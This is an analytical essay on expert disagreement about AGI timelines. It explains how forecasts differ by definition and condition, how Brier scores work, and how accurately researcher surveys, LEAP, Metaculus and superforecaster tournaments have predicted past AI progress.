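# Expert disagreement about the next five to ten years of AI, and what a small pool of informed people means for forecasting

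## Forecasts, scores and the groups that make them

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are estimates of when AI will match or beat skilled humans across most intellectual work. Company heads, academic researchers, economists and amateur forecasters all publish them, and they disagree by decades. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Ege Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put his middle estimate about 20 years away. Erdil had worked professionally on AI forecasts at the research group Epoch AI, so ignorance of the field doesn't explain his date. Even allowing for Erdil having written a year and a half earlier, the two dates are some sixteen years apart, though they are for different milestones.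 Hassabis means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, and Erdil means the full automation of remote work.

An outsider can look at exactly what each forecast claims, how someone could score it, and what sort of person made it. Asking who knows more about AI won't settle the disagreement, because both sides know a great deal, and some people in the field think only a few hundred people understand it well enough to judge.

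### What a forecast claims

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 100% to an event, preferably one with a deadline. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a bit below 30% to the full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from around 15%, and describes these guesses as not very stable. Hassabis's statement has a rough deadline but no probability. If 2029 ends without AGI, nobody can say how wrong he was, because "expects" could mean 55% or 95%.

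When a forecaster predicts a date, the median is the year by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. People often misread it as a prediction that nothing will happen before then. Erdil's median was about 20 years away, yet he gave full automation of remote work around a 30% chance of happening within 10. Someone planning for the next decade could reasonably care more about that 30% than about the median.

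The median is also different from the mode, the single most likely year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who worked on that detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, says it tried to give the timing its writers thought most likely, though one could debate whether this means the median or the mode. The choice matters because these distributions are skewed. They put no probability before today but some past the end of the century, so the median usually falls some years after the mode, and a person could honestly publish either year based on the same beliefs.

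"Median" can also refer to the middle forecast in a group when all the forecasts are put in order. Five people who say 2029, 2030, 2040, 2070 and 2100 have the same median as five people who all say 2040, so a group's median doesn't show how much its members agree.

Some forecasts hold only on a condition. In his essay, for example, Erdil gives about a 10% chance over the next decade to a software-driven intelligence explosion (rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI systems take over AI research). He defines this as algorithmic progress speeding up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubles. He makes several arguments against it and says that if they fail, the odds are about even. The two estimates are consistent if he gives his arguments roughly a one-in-five chance of failing, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A reader who thinks the arguments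 have already failed should use Erdil's 50% estimate instead of his 10%.

A condition attached to a forecast can also shift its median date without readers noticing. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Her median given arrival before 2100 is the year by which she thinks AGI has a 40% chance of having arrived, since 40 is half of 80. That may be ten years or more before her unconditional median, the year at which she reaches 50%. A headline that omits "given arrival before 2100" makes her seem to expect AGI sooner than she does.

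Policymakers have their own reason to want conditional forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a 20% chance of some event doesn't tell an official whether anything she does would change that chance, so they would rather ask how timelines change under different investment or diplomatic choices. (This is a report from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. By their own account, language models drafted most of the text and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) But a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. A government will adopt only one of the several policies that forecasters consider, so the forecasts about the others will never be scored.

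### How to score one

A forecast can't be scored until its question resolves, meaning that the answer is known. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is an ongoing test of forecasting ability for people and language models. Many of its questions are generated from public datasets, so they can be resolved by looking up a number, for example to see whether protests in Niger rose by at least 10%. Its deadlines run from a week to ten years. No such dataset exists for AGI. There is also no universally accepted test for its arrival (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026), so two forecasters could look at the same system in 2029 and disagree about whose forecast was right.

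Once a question resolves, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$(f - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If one person gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens, the first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's score over many questions is the average.

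It's tempting to conclude that the second person knew more. But events with a 10% chance do happen, one time in ten, and when they do, the person who correctly said 10% looks foolish. A little algebra shows what repetition does. If the true chance of an event is *p*, a forecaster who says *f* can expect a score of

$$(f - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The first is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. Karger and colleagues use the Brier score partly for this property. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% has an expected score of 0.09, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.34. On a single question, the worse forecaster still scores better 10% of the time. On twenty independent questions of the same kind, he would score better overall only if at least eight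 of the events happened, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,400.

The questions used to measure forecasting skill need to be separate. If twenty questions about AI all depend on whether one trend continues, their answers will tend to come out the same way, and we learn little more about skill from them than from one question.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. Good forecasters need calibration, but it is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster who can identify half the days as certain to be dry, and says 60% on the others, is just as well calibrated. The second forecaster has a better Brier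 score, 0.12 compared with 0.21, where lower is better.

When a question from a prediction market or forecasting site has not yet resolved, Karger and colleagues score forecasts against the latest crowd forecast as a stopgap, reasoning that crowds get closer to the truth as the deadline approaches. This works for a question about next month, but for one about 2045 it would penalize forecasters for disagreeing with current opinion. A forecaster who was alone in being right could rank near the bottom for most of twenty years. AGI forecasting as a whole has this problem. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without them, nobody can check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

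### What near-term forecasts are about

Forecasters who want an answer within a year or two mostly ask about benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or faults to repair in real software, used to score AI systems. Scores come out soon after each new model does, so questions about them resolve quickly. But Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. They also write that test questions leak into the data on which companies train their models. One remedy is to pool many tests, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does by combining about 40 benchmarks into one figure. Wiblin (2026) calls it the indicator he would choose if he could look at only one, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*,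 a podcast episode recorded in July.

The other common yardstick is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then has an AI system try the same tasks and estimates the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may take far less time, or more. According to Wiblin, the horizon has lately doubled every four months. At that rate it grows 8-fold in a year and 64-fold in two, which is why so many short-timeline forecasts start from this trend.

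METR's time horizon is based on particular tasks, though, nearly all of them cleanly specified work in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, where AI does best. Wiblin adds that the people METR times are new to each piece of software. Someone who knew it well might in some cases need a tenth of the time, which would shorten the horizon to match. He also reports METR's internal rule of thumb that a system with a 50% success rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, so a second try doesn't fix every failure. By mid-2026, METR had no tasks long enough to find the limits of the best systems, and could say only that they often manage work that takes a person 12 to 24 hours.

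### Who makes the forecasts

The largest surveys poll published AI researchers. The AI Impacts project has asked thousands of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), its term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These researchers know how current methods work and where they fail, but usually only within one subfield. An expert on robot grippers may never have trained a large language model. They qualified for the surveys by publishing research. Nobody checked whether they could assign sensible probabilities to events twenty years away, and most have had no occasion to practise.

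Insiders are people with access to an AI company's unreleased systems or unpublished results. What they see can be direct evidence about when AGI will arrive. For instance, the timing depends heavily on whether training a model on work that a computer can check, such as code, also makes it better at work that no computer can check, such as running a small business. Wiblin says that outsiders don't know whether it does, and that the companies may know more from their own experiments. But companies hire for technical and managerial ability, and a person who expects AGI soon has more reason than most to apply. Insiders also speak to influence their audience. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He no longer runs the laboratory day to day, according to Exame's *Demis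 Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), but as Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chair he still has about as much inside access as anyone.

A much smaller set of specialists builds explicit models of AI timelines. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a short history of the method. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain, counted better algorithms as extra computing, and projected when the total would be enough. Later models added a feedback loop in which AI takes over parts of AI research, which brings the date forward. The AI Futures Project, a group whose members wrote *AI 2027*, used METR's time horizons to set how much computing its first milestone, the "Automated Coder", would require. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines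 this milestone as the point where an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a more precise target than "AGI", but it depends on a choice that companies may never have to make.

These specialists know the trend data and each other's arguments better than anyone. They are also self-selected, since people who expect little to happen before 2080 seldom find the question important enough to spend years on. Readers can inspect the models' assumptions, but someone still has to choose the inputs, and giving an output to the nearest quarter-year does not make it precise.

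Superforecasters are generalists chosen solely for their record of accurate probability forecasts, and they are the only group here selected that way. They know how to find base rates (how often things of a given kind happen) and how to revise a forecast when news comes in. Few of them work on AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a 2022 tournament for superforecasters and subject experts, notes that their record comes mainly from short-range political and economic questions. It finds limited evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical fields like AI or to distant dates. It also suggests that they may be less prone to groupthink than subject experts.

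Platform crowds are the users of forecasting sites such as Metaculus and of prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people trade on outcomes. Anyone can join, so a crowd can include AI engineers, retired actuaries and students, and the site combines their views into one number that it keeps updating. Users choose their own questions, so those who pick AI questions are presumably already interested in AI. Scores and money reward accuracy and drive out careless forecasters over time. These incentives are weak on long-range questions, because a trader who is right about 2045 has to wait until then to be paid.

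Members of the general public know AI from the news and from trying it themselves. Survey firms recruit them without regard to knowledge or skill, which makes them a useful baseline. Karger and colleagues asked people with little or no forecasting experience for independent forecasts on the same 200 questions they gave to superforecasters, and took the median of the answers. A specialist group should be able to beat such a median on questions about its own subject.

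These groups overlap. Hassabis is both an insider and a published researcher. Erdil, who gave the late date, built forecasts at Epoch before co-founding Mechanize, which the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced as a startup that aims to automate all work, so he now has a commercial interest in automation too.

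## What experts expect, and how far question wording explains the gaps

Published dates for human-level AI run from 2026 to 2098, and hardly any two refer to the same event. Some of the earliest come from the group behind *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reports that all of them think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development down. They mean roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

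Company heads give similar or even earlier years, with looser definitions. At Davos in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A year later, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), he still thought 2027 possible, and Elon Musk was predicting the end of 2026. TechBullion also reports that Hassabis gave AGI roughly a 50% chance by 2030, some months before he named 2028 or 2029. He didn't attach a probability to the later statement, so it's hard to say whether he had changed his mind.

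Surveys and panels mostly give later dates. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports that the latest AI Impacts survey of researchers produced either 2042 or 2098, depending on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its expert panel's median as 2050. But Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll by the outlet Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said that AGI already exists.

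| Who | When | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews poll, in Playtech | October 2026 | AI at least matches a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for | 22% say it has happened; 66% say it has or will within five years |
| Dario Amodei, in Gizmodo | January 2025 | AI is broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
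| AI Futures authors, in Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best humans without AI | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| The same authors | November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has the full cognitive range of the human brain | 2028 or 2029 |
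| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes for human in a long test, assembles a model car and does well on exam and coding questions | Median October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2042 |
| Ege Erdil | 2025 | AI fully automates remote work | Median about 2045; 30% within ten years |
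| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Experts, same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
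| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

The events in the table vary at least as much as the dates. Changing the event can move the forecast by years, even within a single crowd. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions had a median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one, a lower bar that includes no robot work. People who talk about "timelines" may not have a capability in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists six things they could be dating, including the first visible effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

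### The same researchers, 56 years apart

AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. Portfolio reports that 2,052 replied, about 10%, and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, but the people who gave the 2042 date had seen none of the systems released in 2025 or 2026.

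A 10% response rate would be a serious problem if people with strong views about AI's future were more likely to reply. After the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers completed, AI Impacts checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That is some reassurance, but the organisers can compare only what they know about everyone they invited, and they don't know what non-respondents think about AGI. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underrate the method. The organisers do concede that the survey probably reaches too few staff at frontier companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. The survey is best read as a poll of people who publish at academic conferences.

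The headline year is also not what a typical respondent said. Each respondent supplies three points, either the years by which the event reaches three set probabilities or the probabilities for three set years. As *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, explains, the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then average the curves:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

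Here *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to the event having happened by year *t*, and the headline year is when *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. If half the respondents gave 90% by 2042 and the other half gave 10%, the headline year would be 2042, even though no respondent gave a probability near 50% for that year.

On this measure, the date for HLMI (every task, better and more cheaply) moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT was released. AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two conferences to six venues in 2023, so some of the change may come from asking different people. New wording can't explain the change, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used questions almost all identical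 to those of the earlier rounds.

The 2098 date comes from a different question, about when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents get this question, but most get the HLMI question about tasks. AI Impacts asks both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

These two dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people can also do every occupation better. Someone who gives machines a 50% chance of reaching the tasks milestone by 2042 should give them at least a 50% chance of reaching the occupations milestone by then. The researchers as a group put the occupations date 56 years later. The gap was wider in earlier rounds, which put the occupations date at 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asked whether the 2023 respondents really expected to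 have AI that does everything better than humans and then leave it unused for several generations.

AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, and nobody answered both. The two groups should hold much the same beliefs, so the 56-year gap must come from the questions or from how the analysts process the answers. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large, but think definitions and framing may account for part of it.

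One explanation is that the word "occupation" makes researchers think about adoption as well as feasibility. A researcher who reads "every task" may picture a system passing laboratory tests, while one who reads "every occupation" may picture a world without nurses or judges. That world would require new laws and public acceptance, which the instruction about feasibility was meant to exclude.

Another explanation is that the occupations question leads people to look for the hardest case. It comes after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and after respondents have named a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought hard about that job will give a later date than someone who reads "every task" as most of the tasks that come to mind. If so, the occupations answer is the more careful one, and the 2042 date is too early if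 its definition is taken literally.

Curve fitting may also contribute. Each respondent gives only three points, so a date as distant as 2098 depends heavily on the shape of the curve the analysts draw beyond those points.

Zvi leans towards the least flattering explanation, which is that many respondents haven't thought very hard about either question. Researchers can publish on image segmentation without forming a view about the 2040s. If he's right, their answers are first impressions, and small changes in wording can shift them a lot. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

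*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the answers to the tasks and occupations questions and gets a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual headline from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 50% by 2047, uses only the tasks question, so pooling lowers the chance by about that year from 50% to 20%. Pooling makes sense if both questions are imperfect attempts to measure one belief, but less so if the occupations answers are partly about laws and public acceptance, because the average then mixes two events. Either way, the claim that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" leaves out their answers to the occupations question.

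The Cybernews poll needs similar care because its definition of AGI is much weaker than HLMI, which helps to explain how 22% can say that AGI is already here. 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said it exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers. They may expect the breakthrough soon, think it has already happened, or have answered quickly. The poll had only 103 respondents, so none of these results supports a strong conclusion.

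### What LEAP's 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. It began in 2025 with 339 experts, whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. Because the panel is standing, a change in the results is more likely to mean that people changed their minds than that the sample changed. For instance, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

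LEAP surveyed experts about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, their median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Without the condition, the chances become 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% in about 2057, so the condition brings the headline date forward by some seven years. (This is approximate, because the median expert on one question needn't be the median expert on the other.)

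The definition, by contrast, pushes the date later. A system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be for sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour, and a majority of the panel must agree that it qualifies.

The word "every" matters here because a forecaster could think AI very likely to take over nearly any job you name and still doubt that it will take over all of them. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of taking over each of twenty occupations by 2035. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of it taking over all twenty would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. They wouldn't be independent, since one model would probably do most of this work, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 12% and 90%.

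LEAP's other results support this reading. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to agriculture's and an 11% chance that it will be greater, comparable to the rise of humans. The total is 35%, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. The comparison isn't exact, since the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. Still, these experts evidently think AI could transform society without passing LEAP's test for AGI, so their 2050 date for AGI doesn't mean they expect little change by 2040.

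A looser definition can make an AGI date much earlier. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50% chance of it by 2034. He separately gives a 50% chance that it would then take under ten years for AI to actually do even half of those jobs. A journalist could fairly report his date as 2034 or as sometime in the 2040s, depending on which milestone they meant.

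LEAP has also had trouble with wording. The announcement *Introducing LEAP* said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, independently finds cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the later answer on AGI, which implies only about a 20% chance by 2039. A reader who checked the full report said the announcement had misreported the answers to the scenario question. If the reader is right, the 23% isn't the probability that the scenario will happen, and the two results needn't conflict.

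LEAP also found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from uncertainty within each expert, and about half from disagreement between experts. An invented panel of two shows what this means. Ana thinks AGI will arrive in either 2030 or 2050, with equal chances. Ben thinks it will be either 2050 or 2070. Each has a best guess (2040 for Ana, 2060 for Ben) and thinks it could be wrong by ten years either way, so the variance within each forecast is 10² = 100. Their best guesses lie ten years either side of their shared average of 2050, so the variance between them is also 100. Pooling their forecasts gives a total variance of

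$$\underbrace{100}_{\text{within}} + \underbrace{100}_{\text{between}} = 200$$

which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 years. If Ana and Ben talked until they both had a best guess of 2050, but each remained as unsure as before, the typical error would fall only from 14 years to 10. Ending the disagreement entirely would remove half of the variance but less than a third of the width.

Differences in question wording don't explain the half that comes from disagreement, because LEAP's experts all answered the same questions with the same definitions. Some may have read the words differently, but they weren't forecasting different events the way Hassabis and the AI Impacts respondents were.

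### The gap that remains

Rewording one question moved the AI Impacts date by 56 years, so wording could in principle account for the whole 23-year gap between AI Futures' 2027 and the LEAP experts' 2050. But AI Futures has the earlier date despite setting a higher bar for skill, which is the opposite of what the difference in definitions would predict. AI Futures also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which must be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, while LEAP asks only for the 90th percentile.

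If AI Futures is right, a system skilled enough for LEAP could well exist by the end of 2027. Its price, its release to customers, a few difficult occupations or a hesitant panel could then delay LEAP's date. It's hard to see how these would add two decades, especially since AI Futures also expects AI to be speeding up its own development by then.

Their forecasts carry a condition that LEAP's don't. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters had been unclear about whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen without a government slowdown, and some had assumed one while their supporting documents implied the other. Since August 2026 they have all assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The middle of their range is a 50% chance before 2028. If a slowdown would rule that out, they would have to think a slowdown 60% likely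 to bring the 50% down to 20%. Even then, they would be giving the next fourteen months the same probability that LEAP's experts in effect give the next thirteen years.

News that came out after LEAP's panelists answered in the spring of 2026 explains a few more years of the gap. That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the work. The AI Futures forecasters gave this more weight than any other evidence, and Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. LEAP's experts might also have moved their forecasts if they had known, but a similar shift of three years would still have left them in the late 2040s.

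Erdil's forecast is easier to compare with that of Lifland and colleagues, because the two concern nearly the same event. Erdil forecasts when remote work will be fully automated, and Lifland and colleagues describe Top-Expert-Dominating AI as able to automate all white-collar work. In 2025 Erdil gave his event about a 30% chance within ten years, while Lifland and colleagues give theirs a 35–65% chance within a little over one year. Erdil wrote before the evidence of 2026, but no choice of definition would close the gap between these forecasts.

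People who share a definition can make similar or very different forecasts. Zvi puts the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the AI Futures authors call it "likely", though both read the same METR report. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project published two median dates for the arrival of its Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, although they work together and use the same definition.

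LEAP's question about METR's time horizon removes nearly all the ambiguity. Panelists predicted when an AI system will first have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Yet the three groups almost agreed about the near future. When the survey opened the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours. (A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that most groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months had been too slow.)

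The experts' answers imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December 2026 takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 more, but the median expert expected that to take at least three years, or about two and a half years per doubling. The public's answers imply about seven years per doubling after 2026. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months, the rate Wiblin gave for METR's 50% horizon, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. Some panelists may have expected METR to run out of long enough tasks, which would delay the measurement but not the ability. The rest of the gap is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve after 2026.

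## How accurate surveys and tournaments have been

The groups that disagree about the next decade of AI have also forecast smaller things, such as benchmark scores, games and company revenue, that can now be checked. These forecasts show how well the groups judged the speed of AI progress over one to six years. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, and there is very little evidence on whether skill at the smaller forecasts carries over to dates like 2035 or 2050.

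### Researchers' milestones

The longest record comes from AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016. Besides HLMI, it asked its 352 researchers about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. For each milestone, they gave the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Scott Alexander scored the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, six milestones had come before the researchers' median date, and six had come after it or were overdue. AI had missed only one of the researchers' 90% dates, as it still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

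In Alexander's table, 11 of the milestones had a median date of 2023 or earlier, so about half should have happened by then, and five had. Six of the other 21 had happened early. Most of the early ones involved text or code, such as answering open-ended questions and writing a sorting program in Python. Most of the overdue ones were games or everyday jobs, such as StarCraft, laundry and telephone banking. The researchers got the average pace about right because the forecasts that were too early and those that were too late cancelled out.

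Patrick Levermore (2023) reached a similar verdict by computing a Brier score, where lower is better. He worked out the probability, implied by the researchers' answers, that each milestone would happen within about five and a half years. They had expected around nine milestones to happen, he judged that ten had, and they scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

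The researchers were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who took only their expected total, nine out of 32, and gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored about 0.22, almost as well as they did. Levermore saw slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest, because shuffling their forecasts among the milestones at random gave a worse score of 0.31. But shuffling attaches some very confident forecasts to the wrong milestones, so that score is easy to beat. Levermore also rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which probably made their score a little worse.

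The gap between 0.21 and 0.22 is also smaller than the uncertainty about what happened. In the version Rethink Priorities posted, Levermore notes that changing his mind about two milestones moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

AI Impacts asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, mostly to different people, and this time the forecasts were poor. By the time Alexander wrote, nine of the 32 milestones had happened, eight of them so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. About three such surprises would be normal among 32 milestones. All nine also happened before their new median dates, but that alone proves little, because the earliest of those dates was 2024 and none could have been late yet.

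AI had reached some of the nine milestones before the survey began. The program Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the researchers' median date for that milestone was 2027. Perhaps they saw an old achievement on the list and assumed that they had misunderstood the question. That doesn't explain their forecasts for five more milestones, which they expected to take between four and ten years. In the view of Alexander's judges, ChatGPT met those five when it came out three months after the survey closed.

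Alexander suspects that people with no real model of AI progress choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable, and give the same one whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' predicted date for the median milestone moved by three years. It would not have moved if they had kept to their original dates, and would have moved by six years if they had always given the same waiting time. If he is right, the good result from 2016 was partly luck, since "about seven years" happened to be the right answer for essay-writing in 2016 and the wrong one in 2022.

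In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI and reported that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) warns that errors in the analysis put this result in doubt. Even if correct, it would be weak evidence that expertise makes no difference, because laypeople may have got their dates from experts. AI Impacts expected experts to be too optimistic, since optimists are more likely to enter the field. The surveyed researchers showed no such optimism in 2016, and in 2022 their dates were much too late.

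### Tournaments

Survey respondents have little reason to work hard at their answers, while tournament forecasters often compete for money. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) found that the crowd's forecasts had no overall bias, but that they underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

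The crowd forecast poorly. Its average score was 0.70, while the average for comparable questions across the whole site was 2.17. Higher scores are better, and spreading probability evenly over all the allowed answers scores zero. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or these questions may have attracted less effort despite the prizes. Prieto saw no strong sign that the crowd did worse when forecasting about two years ahead than when forecasting less than a year ahead.

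Metaculus's dates for AGI itself have been unstable. According to Alexander, the median for its easier AGI question began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose again, and dropped sharply in April 2022. By 2023, the crowd's estimate was about 25 years earlier than three years before. At least one of those two estimates must be far off, even though Metaculus gave more weight to its more accurate forecasters throughout.

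The best comparison between types of forecaster comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 of these had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to four AI results that in fact occurred:

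| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

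Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results count as separate pieces of evidence. If they do, we can multiply the probabilities in each column. This gives the whole set a chance of about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 on the experts', which favours the experts by 65 to 1. But all four results happened because language models improved faster than most people expected. If we treat them as a single surprise, the averages favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between, and probably nearer the lower figure.

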